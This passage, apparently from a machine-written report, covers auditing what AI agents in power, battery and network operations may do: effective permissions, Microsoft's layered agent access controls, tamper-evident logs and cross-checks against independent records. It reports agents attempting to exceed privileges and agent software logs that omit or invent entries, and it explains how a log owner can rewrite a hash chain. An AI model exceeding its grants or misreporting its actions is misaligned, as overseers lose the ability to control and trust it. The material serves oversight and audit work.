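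An AI agent connected to the same backbone would have depended on the same faulty check. An auditor should therefore send the gateway a forbidden command in a test environment, not just confirm that the gateway exists. The auditor should also find out how staff would regain control if their usual network were down.

A DNS failure also caused a much larger AWS outage than the Kiro one. In October 2025, an outage lasting about 15 hours took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. In its summary, Amazon traced the outage to a timing fault between two parts of an automated system that manages DNS records. The fault emptied the address record for a major database service, and the automation couldn't repair it. Conventional software therefore already has permission to change DNS records that thousands of companies rely on.

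The evidence about AI is less direct. Three projects show that operators want AI to work on the parts of the network that carry and route traffic, but they don't establish that an AI system can announce a BGP route to other companies' networks. TM Forum's 2024 guide includes a project to make an IP network, which routes internet traffic, more autonomous at the African operator MTN. A China Telecom project uses simulation to reduce failures in its IP network, but predicting a change's effects in simulation doesn't require permission to make the change. Deutsche Telekom is building a successor to RAN Guardian called MINDR, which is meant to diagnose and repair problems across the radio, transport and core networks. In early 2026 Geelen said that MINDR's first production releases would come later that year.

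AI access to DNS is easier to demonstrate on a small scale. Azure's command line can edit a customer's DNS records and internal routes, so an SRE Agent with the necessary permissions could too. It could then take that company's website offline, but it couldn't change other companies' records or the central servers that the whole DNS relies on. An auditor looking for this kind of access should start with the accounts that can change DNS records or announce routes, then trace back to every program that uses them. The auditor should also trace configuration files written by an AI if other software installs them automatically.

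### Why the cloud matters to every other sector

Battery companies, banks and telephone networks often rent computing from the same few providers. UK financial firms, for example, rely heavily on three companies. Among telephone operators, DOCOMO launched a commercial 5G core on AWS and also runs its maintenance agents there, according to Amazon. DOCOMO's radio optimisation also runs on a public cloud, and Deutsche Telekom built RAN Guardian with Google Cloud services.

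Running a network and the tools for repairing it on the same cloud can expose both to the same fault. If an AWS failure disrupted DOCOMO's core, it might also disable the agents that engineers use to diagnose the problem. The risk depends on which data centres each system uses and what backups DOCOMO has. An auditor can test for it by asking the operator to diagnose a fault in an exercise with the cloud connection switched off.

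What an agent can change depends greatly on whose account it uses. A bank's agent on AWS can normally change only what the bank rents, however broad its role. An agent that AWS's own engineers use may be able to change a service that many customers share, as Kiro did with Cost Explorer. If a role with the same flaw had covered a widely used database service, the interruption could have reached power companies, banks and telephone operators at the same time, even if none of them had given an AI any access.

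A cloud customer such as a bank can check AI access to its own account by reviewing its roles and the log of commands. It can't normally see which AI tools the provider's engineers use, or what those tools are allowed to delete. For that, it has to rely on the provider's answers, outside audits of the provider, or a contract that requires the provider to disclose AI access to shared services and report incidents. The public learned about Kiro from a newspaper's unnamed sources two months after the interruption.

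## Checking what an AI system is permitted to do

An operator's permission list rarely shows everything an AI agent can do. The agent may inherit rights from a group, find a second credential, or run a script that has more access than the agent's own account. An auditor therefore has to work out the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it could do by any route, and compare them with what it was granted.

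### Working out effective permission

The auditor applies the test from the battery-charging example to every route, then combines the results.

permission on one route = what the tool can request **and** the credential permits **and** the network lets through **and** the equipment accepts

effective permission = everything that at least one route allows

In the fictional battery example, the agent's grant covers charging at Site A, between 0 and 20 megawatts. The auditor finds that the agent's service account belongs to a group that can set both charging and discharging at Sites A, B and C. One of the agent's tools sets charging at any site specified in the request, and another runs scripts. The server that runs the scripts also holds a maintenance token that can raise the 20-megawatt cap.

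| Route | What the agent could do | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Charging tool with its own account | Set charging at A, B and C | Only at A |
| Script tool with its own account | Set charging and discharging at A, B and C | Only charging at A |
| Script tool with the maintenance token | Raise the cap | No |

The agent's effective access level is "administer", although its grant covers only charging. Removing the script tool would close the last two routes, but the agent could still charge batteries at two sites outside its grant until the operator removed its account from the group.

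Each new credential or script can open further routes, so the auditor repeats the calculation until a pass finds nothing new. The calculation also includes other agents. If the battery agent can ask a scheduling agent to act, and the scheduler doesn't check who is asking, the battery agent in effect has the scheduler's permissions too. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should check every tool call against the authority of the person who started the task. Many systems instead trust a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

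Like an access level, the result of a permissions check includes actions the model might never attempt, because a model update or an unusual input can change what it attempts.

### Where the check runs

An audit of what an AI system is permitted to do should count a limit only if something other than the model enforces it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that several of their protections failed in practice. Security rules in an agent's instruction files only steer the model's output, and later text can override them. In all four agents, the check on which files the agent could open ran at the same privilege level as the software that handled incoming text, so a flaw in that software could defeat the check too.

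These were personal assistants rather than industrial products, but an auditor at a power station faces the same question of whether the agent, or the software running it, could change or skip the check. It probably couldn't if the site controller or a separate gateway does the checking. If the check is part of the agent's own program, the auditor has to test it. The auditor should not count an instruction in the prompt as a check.

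### Six ways to limit an agent

| Control | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based permission | Actions outside the agent's role | The role is too broad, or allows any value at any time |
| Delegated identity | The agent exceeding the rights of the person it acts for | That person has very wide rights |
| Short-lived grants | Use of access after a job is finished | The harm happens before the grant expires |
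| Limits on parameters | Values outside a set range | Permitted values add up to something harmful |
| One-way data link | Commands arriving over that link | There is another way in, or people act on the AI's output |
| Approval by a person | Actions that the person recognises as wrong | The person approves without looking, or the command changes afterwards |

Roles are the easiest of these to audit because an operator can print them out. But a role usually permits an operation without restricting what the operation applies to. Even read access can be too broad, since an agent that is allowed to look up any device can map the whole network.

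With delegated identity, the agent acts for a person and cannot do more than that person could. The agent's permissions therefore vary by user, so an auditor has to calculate them for the user with the broadest permissions. Engineers often have broad rights, as the Kiro interruption at Amazon showed, so the agent needs its own limits as well. Delegation also works badly at night, when an agent may have to respond to a fault with nobody logged in.

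Industrial operators already give suppliers short-lived remote access, limited to maintenance windows, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). The guide warns that this access must be granted promptly, or staff will find ways around the controls. An expiry time does little to limit the damage from a mistake as fast as Knight Capital's.

Limits on parameters have a similar gap. A battery agent that switches between 0 and 20 megawatts every minute stays within its permitted range, so it also needs a limit on how often it can change the setting. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such cumulative effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

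A one-way link can be a hardware device, called a data diode, that physically carries data in only one direction. A stolen password or badly written policy can't reverse it, so it is the most dependable of the six for an AI that only needs to read data. It doesn't work for an agent that has to send commands. It also protects only the cable it is installed on, so a forgotten modem or a USB stick can bypass it.

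Approval works only if it applies to the exact command that runs. In Zhao's example, a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window for the email that lacked a grant, but that click did not authorise sending it. For the battery, an approval should specify the site, the power and the time. Nobody can tell from a record whether the person understood what they approved.

### Microsoft's system for network agents

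*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that combines most of these controls. It governs more than 20 AI agents that help run a cloud network across hundreds of data centres, and had been in production for eight months at the time of the paper.

Every request carries a combined identity made up of the user's token, the agent's identity and the context, such as the incident the agent is working on. The system allows only what all three permit. It applies the permissions in five layers, each narrower than the one before.

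| Layer | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The user must belong to a certain security group |
| Tool | This agent may use the topology service but not the device proxy |
| Function | It may get a device's details but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that starts with "prod" |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices |

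Agents can read from the core platform and, through a proxy, from network devices, but they don't have permission to write to either. They can't connect directly to a device. When something needs changing, an agent hands the job to a playbook, a script with a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. Microsoft has more than 60 playbooks.

### One request through the checks

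Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a link in one data centre keeps failing, and the agent asks the topology service for a device's details. The system then makes six checks:

1. The engineer's token is current and the agent's identity is valid.
2. The identity belongs to the required security group.
3. The role may use the topology service.
4. The role may call the function that gets device details.
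5. The data centre named in the request is one the role covers.
6. The request belongs to an active incident and stays within its limits.

The request fails if any check fails. The whole process takes 3.2 milliseconds on average.

The agent concludes from the answer that the device needs a different setting. If it asks to update the configuration, the fourth check blocks the request because the agent's role doesn't include that function. The agent can recommend a playbook instead. The playbook runs under its own identity, with write access that covers only its task, and elevated access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

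The agents are not strictly read-only if they can choose a playbook and a device and start the run without anyone's approval, because they can then change the device within the playbook's limits. This probably happens. Malik and colleagues write that agents "autonomously" resolved more than 1,400 tasks, which is close to their count of 1,474 playbook runs. An auditor would record this as acting alone within limits. It is still much safer than letting the agent write its own commands. To find out how much safer, the auditor should read each playbook and work out what it would do with the worst inputs an agent could give it.

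Agents can also write to telemetry systems and to the company's internal and software-release tools, subject to each tool's rules. An auditor would check whether anything written there flows automatically into the live network. The access policies are files in a code repository, and a change takes effect within 30 seconds of being merged. Anyone who can approve a change to these files has "administer" access, so no agent should be able to approve one.

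The teams that own the tools write these policies. After Microsoft moved to this arrangement, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Faster changes suit the engineers, but a week-old permission list may already be wrong. The arrangement also relies on every tool team knowing enough about security to write a good policy. Some rules are hard to write because the parameter limits match patterns in text. For example, a rule that blocks names starting with "prod" would miss a live system whose name starts differently.

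### What zero unauthorised writes means

Malik and colleagues report that, over the eight months, agents made 47 detected attempts to exceed their privileges. The system blocked all of them, and there were no unauthorised writes. It also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Agents regularly ran into the limits by requesting tools outside their scope after the model had hallucinated abilities.

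The count of zero unauthorised writes is less impressive than it looks. Agents had no permission to write to the core platform or the devices, so an unauthorised write there could have happened only if the access system itself failed. The count also seems to come from that system's own records, which would miss any write that bypassed it. If a careless policy allowed a harmful write, the count would exclude it because it was authorised.

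Even if the records are perfect, finding no violations in them only limits how common violations could be. If each operation has a probability *p* of being a violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*.

The right value of *n* is unclear, and the bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The paper's abstract mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks, while its table of results gives 450 a day across all the agents. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though playbooks might account for it if each run involves many operations.

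| Trials | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent operations (450 a day for 243 days) | 109,350 | About 1 in 36,000 |
| Playbook runs | 1,474 | About 0.2%, or 1 in 490 |
| Detected attempts to exceed privileges | 47 | About 6% |

The bound of 1 in 36,000 is probably too optimistic, because most agent operations are presumably reads, which can't be unauthorised writes. Playbook runs are a more relevant count, since playbooks do the writing. The last row instead covers how often a similar attempt might succeed. Blocking 47 out of 47 attempts is still consistent with one in 16 getting through.

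All three bounds assume that the trials are independent and that every violation would appear in the records. If only half of the violations appeared, each bound would roughly double. If some kind of violation left no record, a count of zero would provide no evidence about how often it happened, even after many months. Comparing the system's records with the network devices' own change logs would be a much better test.

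### Official guidance for industrial sites

Microsoft can put a proxy in front of its network devices to check who sent each request, but many industrial sites can't yet do this. CISA's April 2026 guide, written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, is about bringing "zero trust" to such sites. A zero-trust system checks each request instead of trusting everything on the internal network.

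According to the guide, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and operators may share powerful accounts. Newer industrial protocols can authenticate commands, but sites often leave the feature off to keep older equipment working. The guide also says operators can't enforce read-only remote access without privileged access management, which is software that controls and records the use of powerful accounts. So if a supplier says its AI has a "read-only connection" to an older plant, the auditor should ask what makes it read-only, because the only restriction may be that the supplier's software has no "write" button.

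Where the equipment can't check identities, the guide recommends checking them before a connection reaches it, for example at the guarded machine that remote users go through. Some controllers can also set read and write permissions for individual data points, which would let an AI system read a tank's level but not change the target level.

The guide also requires emergency access, because a safeguard that locks out an operator during an accident is dangerous. Sites often provide this access through "break-glass" accounts that bypass the normal limits. An auditor should include these accounts when calculating effective permissions and check that no agent can read their passwords.

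The zero-trust guide doesn't discuss AI, but CISA published guidance on AI in OT in December 2025. The firmest statement in that guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent information and may be too unreliable. These are decisions about physical safety, such as whether to shut down a boiler as its pressure rises.

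The guidance is less strict about other kinds of control. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. It recommends designs that push data out of the OT network over designs that give the AI a standing connection into it. Operators should also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

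This guidance is voluntary, but an operator can turn it into a policy an auditor can check, such as "no language model's account can write to a safety system". The zero-trust guide recommends separating safety systems from ordinary control systems, which gives the auditor a clear boundary to test.

### Automatic checks for excess permission

A large company may have hundreds of agents, so software that could spot the ones with too much access would help. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each method had to flag the permissions that an agent's task didn't need. The methods' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, fall with both missed problems and false alarms.

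A combination of five rules scored 0.654, only a little better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every permission. The rules found 91% of the excess permissions, but these figures imply that only about half of the permissions they flagged were excess, compared with about 43% if every permission were flagged.

A language model scored somewhat higher than the rules, 0.695 against 0.648, on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. However, other language models had supplied the "correct" answers for 661 of the configurations, so part of its score may reflect similarity between the models' answers.

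The averages also don't show how widely the rules' scores varied between sources, from 0.411 to 0.961. Zhao notes in the paper on auditable claims that on two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. The 0.961 came from a source that always listed the needed permission first, so a rule that looked only at the order of the list got a perfect score there. In another source, "excess" meant that the agent hadn't used the permission in one recorded run, so a permission that is necessary but rarely used could be counted as excess.

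None of the configurations came from power stations or banks. These methods read only what a configuration declares, so they would miss the battery agent's maintenance token, which was stored on a server and not in the agent's configuration. An auditor could reasonably use such a scanner to decide which agents to examine first, but should still examine the agents with clean results.

### A permission test that avoids live equipment

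Testing permissions on a live site is risky because the equipment may carry out a forbidden command that gets through. CISA's zero-trust guide warns that even an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. The auditor should therefore collect settings from the live site and send commands only to a copy of it.

The auditor first asks the operator to export the roles, group memberships, firewall rules and gateway policy, all with dates and version numbers. For old controllers, existing backups may hold the settings. From these records, the auditor works out the effective permission on every route and marks anything beyond the grant. The auditor often finds the worst problems in this step alone, which sends nothing to the equipment.

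Next, the operator builds a test copy with the same gateway software and policy, connected to a simulated controller. CISA's AI guidance suggests starting with simple tests and moving to more realistic ones, which can include real hardware that isn't in service. The copy needs its own credentials. The operator must confirm that these don't work on the live site and that the copy has no network path to the live site.

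The auditor then sends requests through the agent's test account, without involving the model, to see whether anything blocks them. Testing through the model isn't enough, because it might decline to raise the cap once but do so another time. For a battery agent allowed to charge at 0 to 20 megawatts at Site A, the auditor might send these requests:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Charge Site A at 20 megawatts | Accepted |
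| Charge Site A at 21 megawatts | Refused |
| Charge Site B at 10 megawatts | Refused |
| Discharge Site A at 5 megawatts | Refused |
| Raise the cap to 25 megawatts | Refused |
| Charge Site A at 10 megawatts with a token cancelled a minute ago | Refused |
| Switch Site A between 0 and 20 megawatts every minute | Refused after a few changes, if the grant limits their frequency |

If the copy refuses even the first request, which is permitted, it is probably broken, and its other refusals don't show that the access limits work. After each request, the auditor should check the simulated controller's setpoint as well as the reply, because software can return an error after it has already made the change. If the agent can start scripts or ask other agents to act, the auditor repeats the forbidden requests through those scripts and agents.

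Before relying on the results, the auditor compares the copy's policy files and software versions with the live site's. Any difference, such as a newer gateway or a missing firewall rule, limits what the test can show. If the copy matches the live site and accepts the 21-megawatt request, the live agent can almost certainly exceed its grant, even if it never has. If the copy refuses every forbidden request, the auditor can report that those limits held on the tested routes under that version of the policy.

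The operator should fix any gap through the site's normal change process, with engineers and safety staff reviewing the fix. Until then, the operator can cancel the agent's token or switch the site to local-only control, if the engineers have confirmed that the batteries can run safely without the agent.

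## Checking the logs

The permission tests establish what the battery agent could do, but the auditor needs logs to find out what it did on a given day. Someone may have changed the log entries, or some actions may never have been logged. Most security features for logs deal only with changed entries.

### What each record should contain

A useful record lets the auditor work out which agent sent a command, on whose authority, and what happened next. The examples below are for a fictional agent that sets battery output.

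| Field | Example | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Battery agent 2.4, model 3.1 | The agent's software; the gateway also records which program connected |
| Person it acts for | Head of operations | The authorisation server, which issues grants |
| Grant | Grant 5531 | The authorisation server |
| Tool | Output-setting tool | The agent's software |
| Exact arguments | Site A, discharge, 12 megawatts | The agent's software and the gateway, separately |
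| Result | Output now 12 megawatts | The site controller |
| Time | 14:05:10 | Every writer, from synchronised clocks |
| Shared identifier | Command 0417 | The agent's software creates it and the others copy it |

If the agent's software wrote all of these fields, its log could show a grant that nobody issued. In Zhao's teaching example, one email passes because three separate records match. The authorisation server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. All three list the same recipient and attachment.

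Ordinary program code should write the agent's part of the record, because a language model may misreport what it read or why it acted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes this point and cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The paper recommends counting how often an agent has used each approval, since software that retries a command or restarts after a crash can use one approval several times.

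Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of log fields matters in 240 trial runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Using a log of tool calls alone, they detected 20 of the 120 faults. Using a fuller log, which also showed what the agent had read, what it had stored in memory and which approvals it had used, they detected 118. There were no false alarms with either log. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fuller log, so the gap would probably be smaller for faults someone else had chosen.

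Agents can also pass work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that an audit trail must therefore let auditors reconstruct the whole chain of decisions and actions. If the battery agent passes a task to a scheduling agent, both agents' log entries for that task should carry the same identifier.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

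A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries in a log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for AI agents, builds its chain like this:

1. Each new entry gets the next number in the sequence.
2. The software calculates the entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the new number and the new entry's contents.
3. It stores both hashes with the entry.
4. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch or missing number.

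Suppose the log has 1,201 entries and someone changes "25 megawatts" to "20 megawatts" in entry 500. That entry's hash no longer matches its contents. If the person recalculates the hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the contents of entry 501, so the person has to recalculate that entry's hash too, and so on to the end of the log.

But a person with full control of the log can recalculate all 702 hashes from entry 500 onwards in well under a second, and the new chain will pass every check. Signing the log doesn't prevent this if the same person holds the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

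The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash, held by another party. If the operator sent the hash of entry 1,000 to an outside timestamping service at 8 pm, the auditor would notice a rewritten chain because its hash for that entry wouldn't match the service's copy. Entries 1,001 to 1,201 could still be rewritten undetected until the next checkpoint, so busy systems need frequent checkpoints.

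Checking one entry among millions is slow with a chain. A tree of hashes, often called a Merkle tree, solves this. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The hash at the top depends on every entry, and an outside party can hold it as a checkpoint.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor can use these to recalculate the top hash and compare it with the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

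Web security already uses such trees to log billions of the certificates that identify websites, according to *Right to History* (2026). The tree also helps protect privacy, because the auditor can verify one command without reading the rest.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

None of these methods can detect an action that was never logged. If the agent's software doesn't write an entry for a command, the next entry takes the next number, and the hashes and the checkpoint still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system with both a hash chain and a tree, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach it but can't establish that it received all of them.

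Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions:

- **Coverage.** The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, for example with the log of an independent gateway that every command must pass.
- **Authorisation.** If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that a person approved the action with its exact arguments.
- **Completeness as well as integrity.** The auditor must test separately whether entries are unchanged and whether any are missing.

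Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never show that the agent had a grant for every command it sent. The proof compares two possible histories of the same day. In one, the agent sends commands A and B, both with grants. In the other, it also sends command C without a grant and leaves C out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, including its hashes and signatures.

The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the history includes C and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't.

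Similarly, if the agent's log is the only record that someone approved a command, an auditor can't confirm the approval from it, because the log could contain the same entry even if nobody had approved the command.

A gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because it contains C in only one of them. Zhao's proof assumes that the gateway records accurately and that the agent's team can't alter the log. Even then, the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a command could still reach the equipment by bypassing the gateway.

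### Testing an outside log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this difference on AI coding agents. They planted 28 falsifications in the log that an agent's software kept about its own runs, half of them omissions and half invented entries. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them. Comparing the log in both directions with one kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

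The hash chain worked as designed, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them. They were false from the start.

Omissions also happen without anyone planting them. In 19 of one set of 28 runs, the logs from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent's software had refused these calls without recording the requests or the refusals. The logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only by comparing SWE-agent's logs with the outside log.

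In a review of 16 frameworks for building agents, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. An operator who buys an agent should therefore expect to add an independent record.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside log. Dai and colleagues gave AI models and people a mix of original and altered logs, without the outside log. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Twenty human readers, working in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered logs by majority vote.

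In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs. These were all real gaps in SWE-agent's records, and the comparison raised no false alarms.

These coding tasks took at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to a battery site. Whether an outside log exposes false information also depends on where it is recorded. In another experiment, false information reached both the model and the agent's log, so a log of the model's traffic contained it too. A separate record of what the computer's processes had done exposed the false information in all 11 cases. At a battery site, the site controller's record of what the equipment did serves this purpose.

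An operator could also rewrite the outside log. If a supplier hosts the model, the auditor can ask for the supplier's copy of the traffic and compare the two. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside log exactly.

### One day's commands at a battery site

Suppose an operator claims that a grant covered every command its battery agent sent on 12 November 2026. The auditor collects four records for that day.

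| Record | Writer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in battery output | Site controllers | 1,205 |
| Commands from the agent's account | Gateway | 1,204 |
| Commands covered by a grant | Authorisation server | 1,202 |
| Commands in the agent's log | The agent's software | 1,201 |

Comparing these totals isn't enough, because a missing entry and an invented one would cancel out. The auditor matches individual entries by identifier, site, power and time, and searches in both directions. The search should extend a few minutes beyond midnight at each end in case the clocks are out of sync. Here every entry in the agent's log matches a gateway command, and every gateway command matches a change at a battery. All 1,201 logged commands have grants, which leaves four changes to explain.

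| Changes | In the gateway's log? | In the agent's log? | Grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,201 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | No |

The single command with a grant but no log entry is the least worrying. The agent's software may have crashed after sending the command but before logging it. The command doesn't count against the claim, since a grant covered it whoever sent it, but the agent's log is probably incomplete. The next records to fetch are the software's crash reports and the authorisation server's count of how often the agent used that grant. If the grant allowed one command and the agent sent the same one twice, the second had no valid grant.

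The two commands with neither a log entry nor a grant could contradict the claim. However, an engineer may have borrowed the agent's account for a test, or the authorisation server may have lost a grant. The verdict on each command is undecidable until the auditor knows who sent it, which the gateway's record of which program connected should show. If the agent sent even one of them, and the authorisation server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, that command contradicts the claim. That period may start days before the command, because a grant issued on Monday can cover a command on Thursday.

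The remaining change has no matching gateway command, and its cause can't be determined yet. Someone at the site may have changed the output by hand, the battery's protection system may have cut the power, or the gateway may have failed to write an entry. A command may also have reached the battery by a route that avoids the gateway, in which case the auditor can't use the gateway's log to show that every command was recorded on any day. Because of that possibility, the auditor should investigate this change first, fetching the site controller's event log, which may show whether the change was local or remote, and then the firewall log.

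The auditor therefore cannot yet decide whether the claim as a whole is supported. If the two commands turn out to be an engineer's test and the last change turns out to be a protection trip, the auditor can mark the claim "supported", provided the permission checks found no route around the gateway. The auditor would still report the engineer's use of the agent's account as a separate finding.

Site controllers can miss changes too. The site's electricity meter provides a rough check that doesn't depend on any command log. If the recorded changes imply the batteries delivered 80 megawatt-hours but the meter measured 95, something probably changed the output without leaving an entry. This check would miss a brief change because the effect on the total would be too small.

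### What the law requires

Trading firms have to keep detailed records of orders, but no comparable rule covers the commands an AI system sends to a battery or a telephone network. The main logging rules for the North American grid and for high-risk AI in the EU are much less specific.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP-007, version 6 | Utilities log successful logins, failed access attempts and detected malicious code on the more important grid systems | The commands that a logged-in account sends |
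| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems can record events automatically | A list of fields, except for remote biometric identification |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logs that someone else controls |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Companies that use the system monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logs that someone else controls |

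CIP-007 is a security standard written to help utilities detect and investigate intrusions. It requires an alert when logging fails, which would help an auditor explain a missing hour in the logs. But a utility could comply fully and still have no record of the power levels its AI requested. Utilities only have to keep logs from control centres and other high-impact systems for 90 days, so a claim about March may be impossible to check by July.

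Article 12, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't specify who must write the logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically satisfy this requirement and still contain too little detail to show whether anyone could have overseen the system effectively.

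Article 19 sets how long providers must keep logs, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching duty for companies that use the system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Both articles cover logs that the AI system generates, but probably not the log of a separate gateway, which is the record an auditor needs most.

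The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The listed uses include AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI system used only to improve performance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A battery agent that buys cheap electricity could therefore fall outside the rules, unless its failure could start a fire. If a private company starts using a high-risk system before the rules apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must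 comply by 2 August 2030.

An operator can fill many of these gaps sooner through a contract that requires its AI supplier to record the fields listed above, keep them for as long as auditors might need them, and hand them over on request.

### Draft standards

Slow progress on technical standards was one reason for the EU's delay. According to Zhao, two standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026: the international ISO/IEC 24970, which was in its final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1, which was awaiting approval. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

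The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft on agents' identities that requires tamper-evident audit records. As Zhao points out, the minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments. A compliant record might therefore show that an agent changed a battery's output without showing the new value.

The software-security group OWASP has a stricter requirement for security-critical actions that an agent starts itself. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the log must record who approved the action, when it happened, its parameters and the outcome.

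Zhao proposes that standards name an independent source to record each important type of action, and require auditors to compare those records regularly with the agent's log. This would make many more claims checkable, including claims about actions missing from the agent's log, which better log fields can't help with.

### Privacy and storage

A detailed log can become a security risk. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the log contains the data it is meant to protect. Records from home batteries, for example, could reveal when people are usually out.

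Replacing private details with hashes only partly protects them. If a field can hold only a few thousand customer numbers, anyone can hash them all and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes, which no one can reproduce without a secret key, and keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access. An auditor will still need the real values for some fields, such as the power and the site. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule uses.

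Operators can delete private data from a log without breaking its hash chain. In aiAuthZ's design, the chain covers a hash of the private data, so the software can erase the data after the retention period and leave the hash in place. The software records the erasure as a separate log entry. An auditor can still confirm that the system made a decision and what the outcome was, but can't see the erased details, so the retention period should be long enough for an audit to begin before the data is erased.

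Storage is rarely a good excuse for missing records. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, records averaged 524 bytes, and records of actions averaged 711. At 711 bytes each, records of 1,201 commands a day take up less than a megabyte. If each of 60,000 home batteries received 1,200 commands a day, the records would total about 51 gigabytes a day, or 19 terabytes a year, which a company with that many customers can afford. A second, independent log would roughly double the storage.

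Images are the main exception. Auditing an agent that works by reading screens may require archiving its screenshots, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate that those from a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. An operator can reduce this by saving only the part of the screen that the agent used, or by connecting the agent directly to the equipment's data so that the log holds numbers instead of pictures.

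## Monitoring for access that should not happen

An audit covers a period that has already ended. If an auditor reviews a battery site every quarter, an agent that gains an extra permission the day after a review could use it for three months before anyone looks. Continuous monitoring software checks logins, network traffic and commands as they happen and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Staff still need audits, because they need the inventory and the list of grants to know what counts as suspicious.

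Monitoring activity inside a network matters for AI agents because they usually hold valid credentials. North American grid rules long focused on keeping intruders outside a security perimeter. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that this left a gap, because the rules treated vendors and individuals with authorised access as trustworthy even though they could still introduce a risk. An AI agent with a service account also has authorised access and could introduce a similar risk.

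### Six signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What it could show about an AI system | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| New or unusual use of a credential | An agent is using an account that nobody gave it | Extra staff log in during a storm |
| Traffic on a path that should be empty | An agent has a route that nobody approved | Operators switch to the backup control centre |
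| A connection from a control network to a model provider | AI software is running where the inventory lists none | An engineer plugs in a laptop that has a coding assistant |
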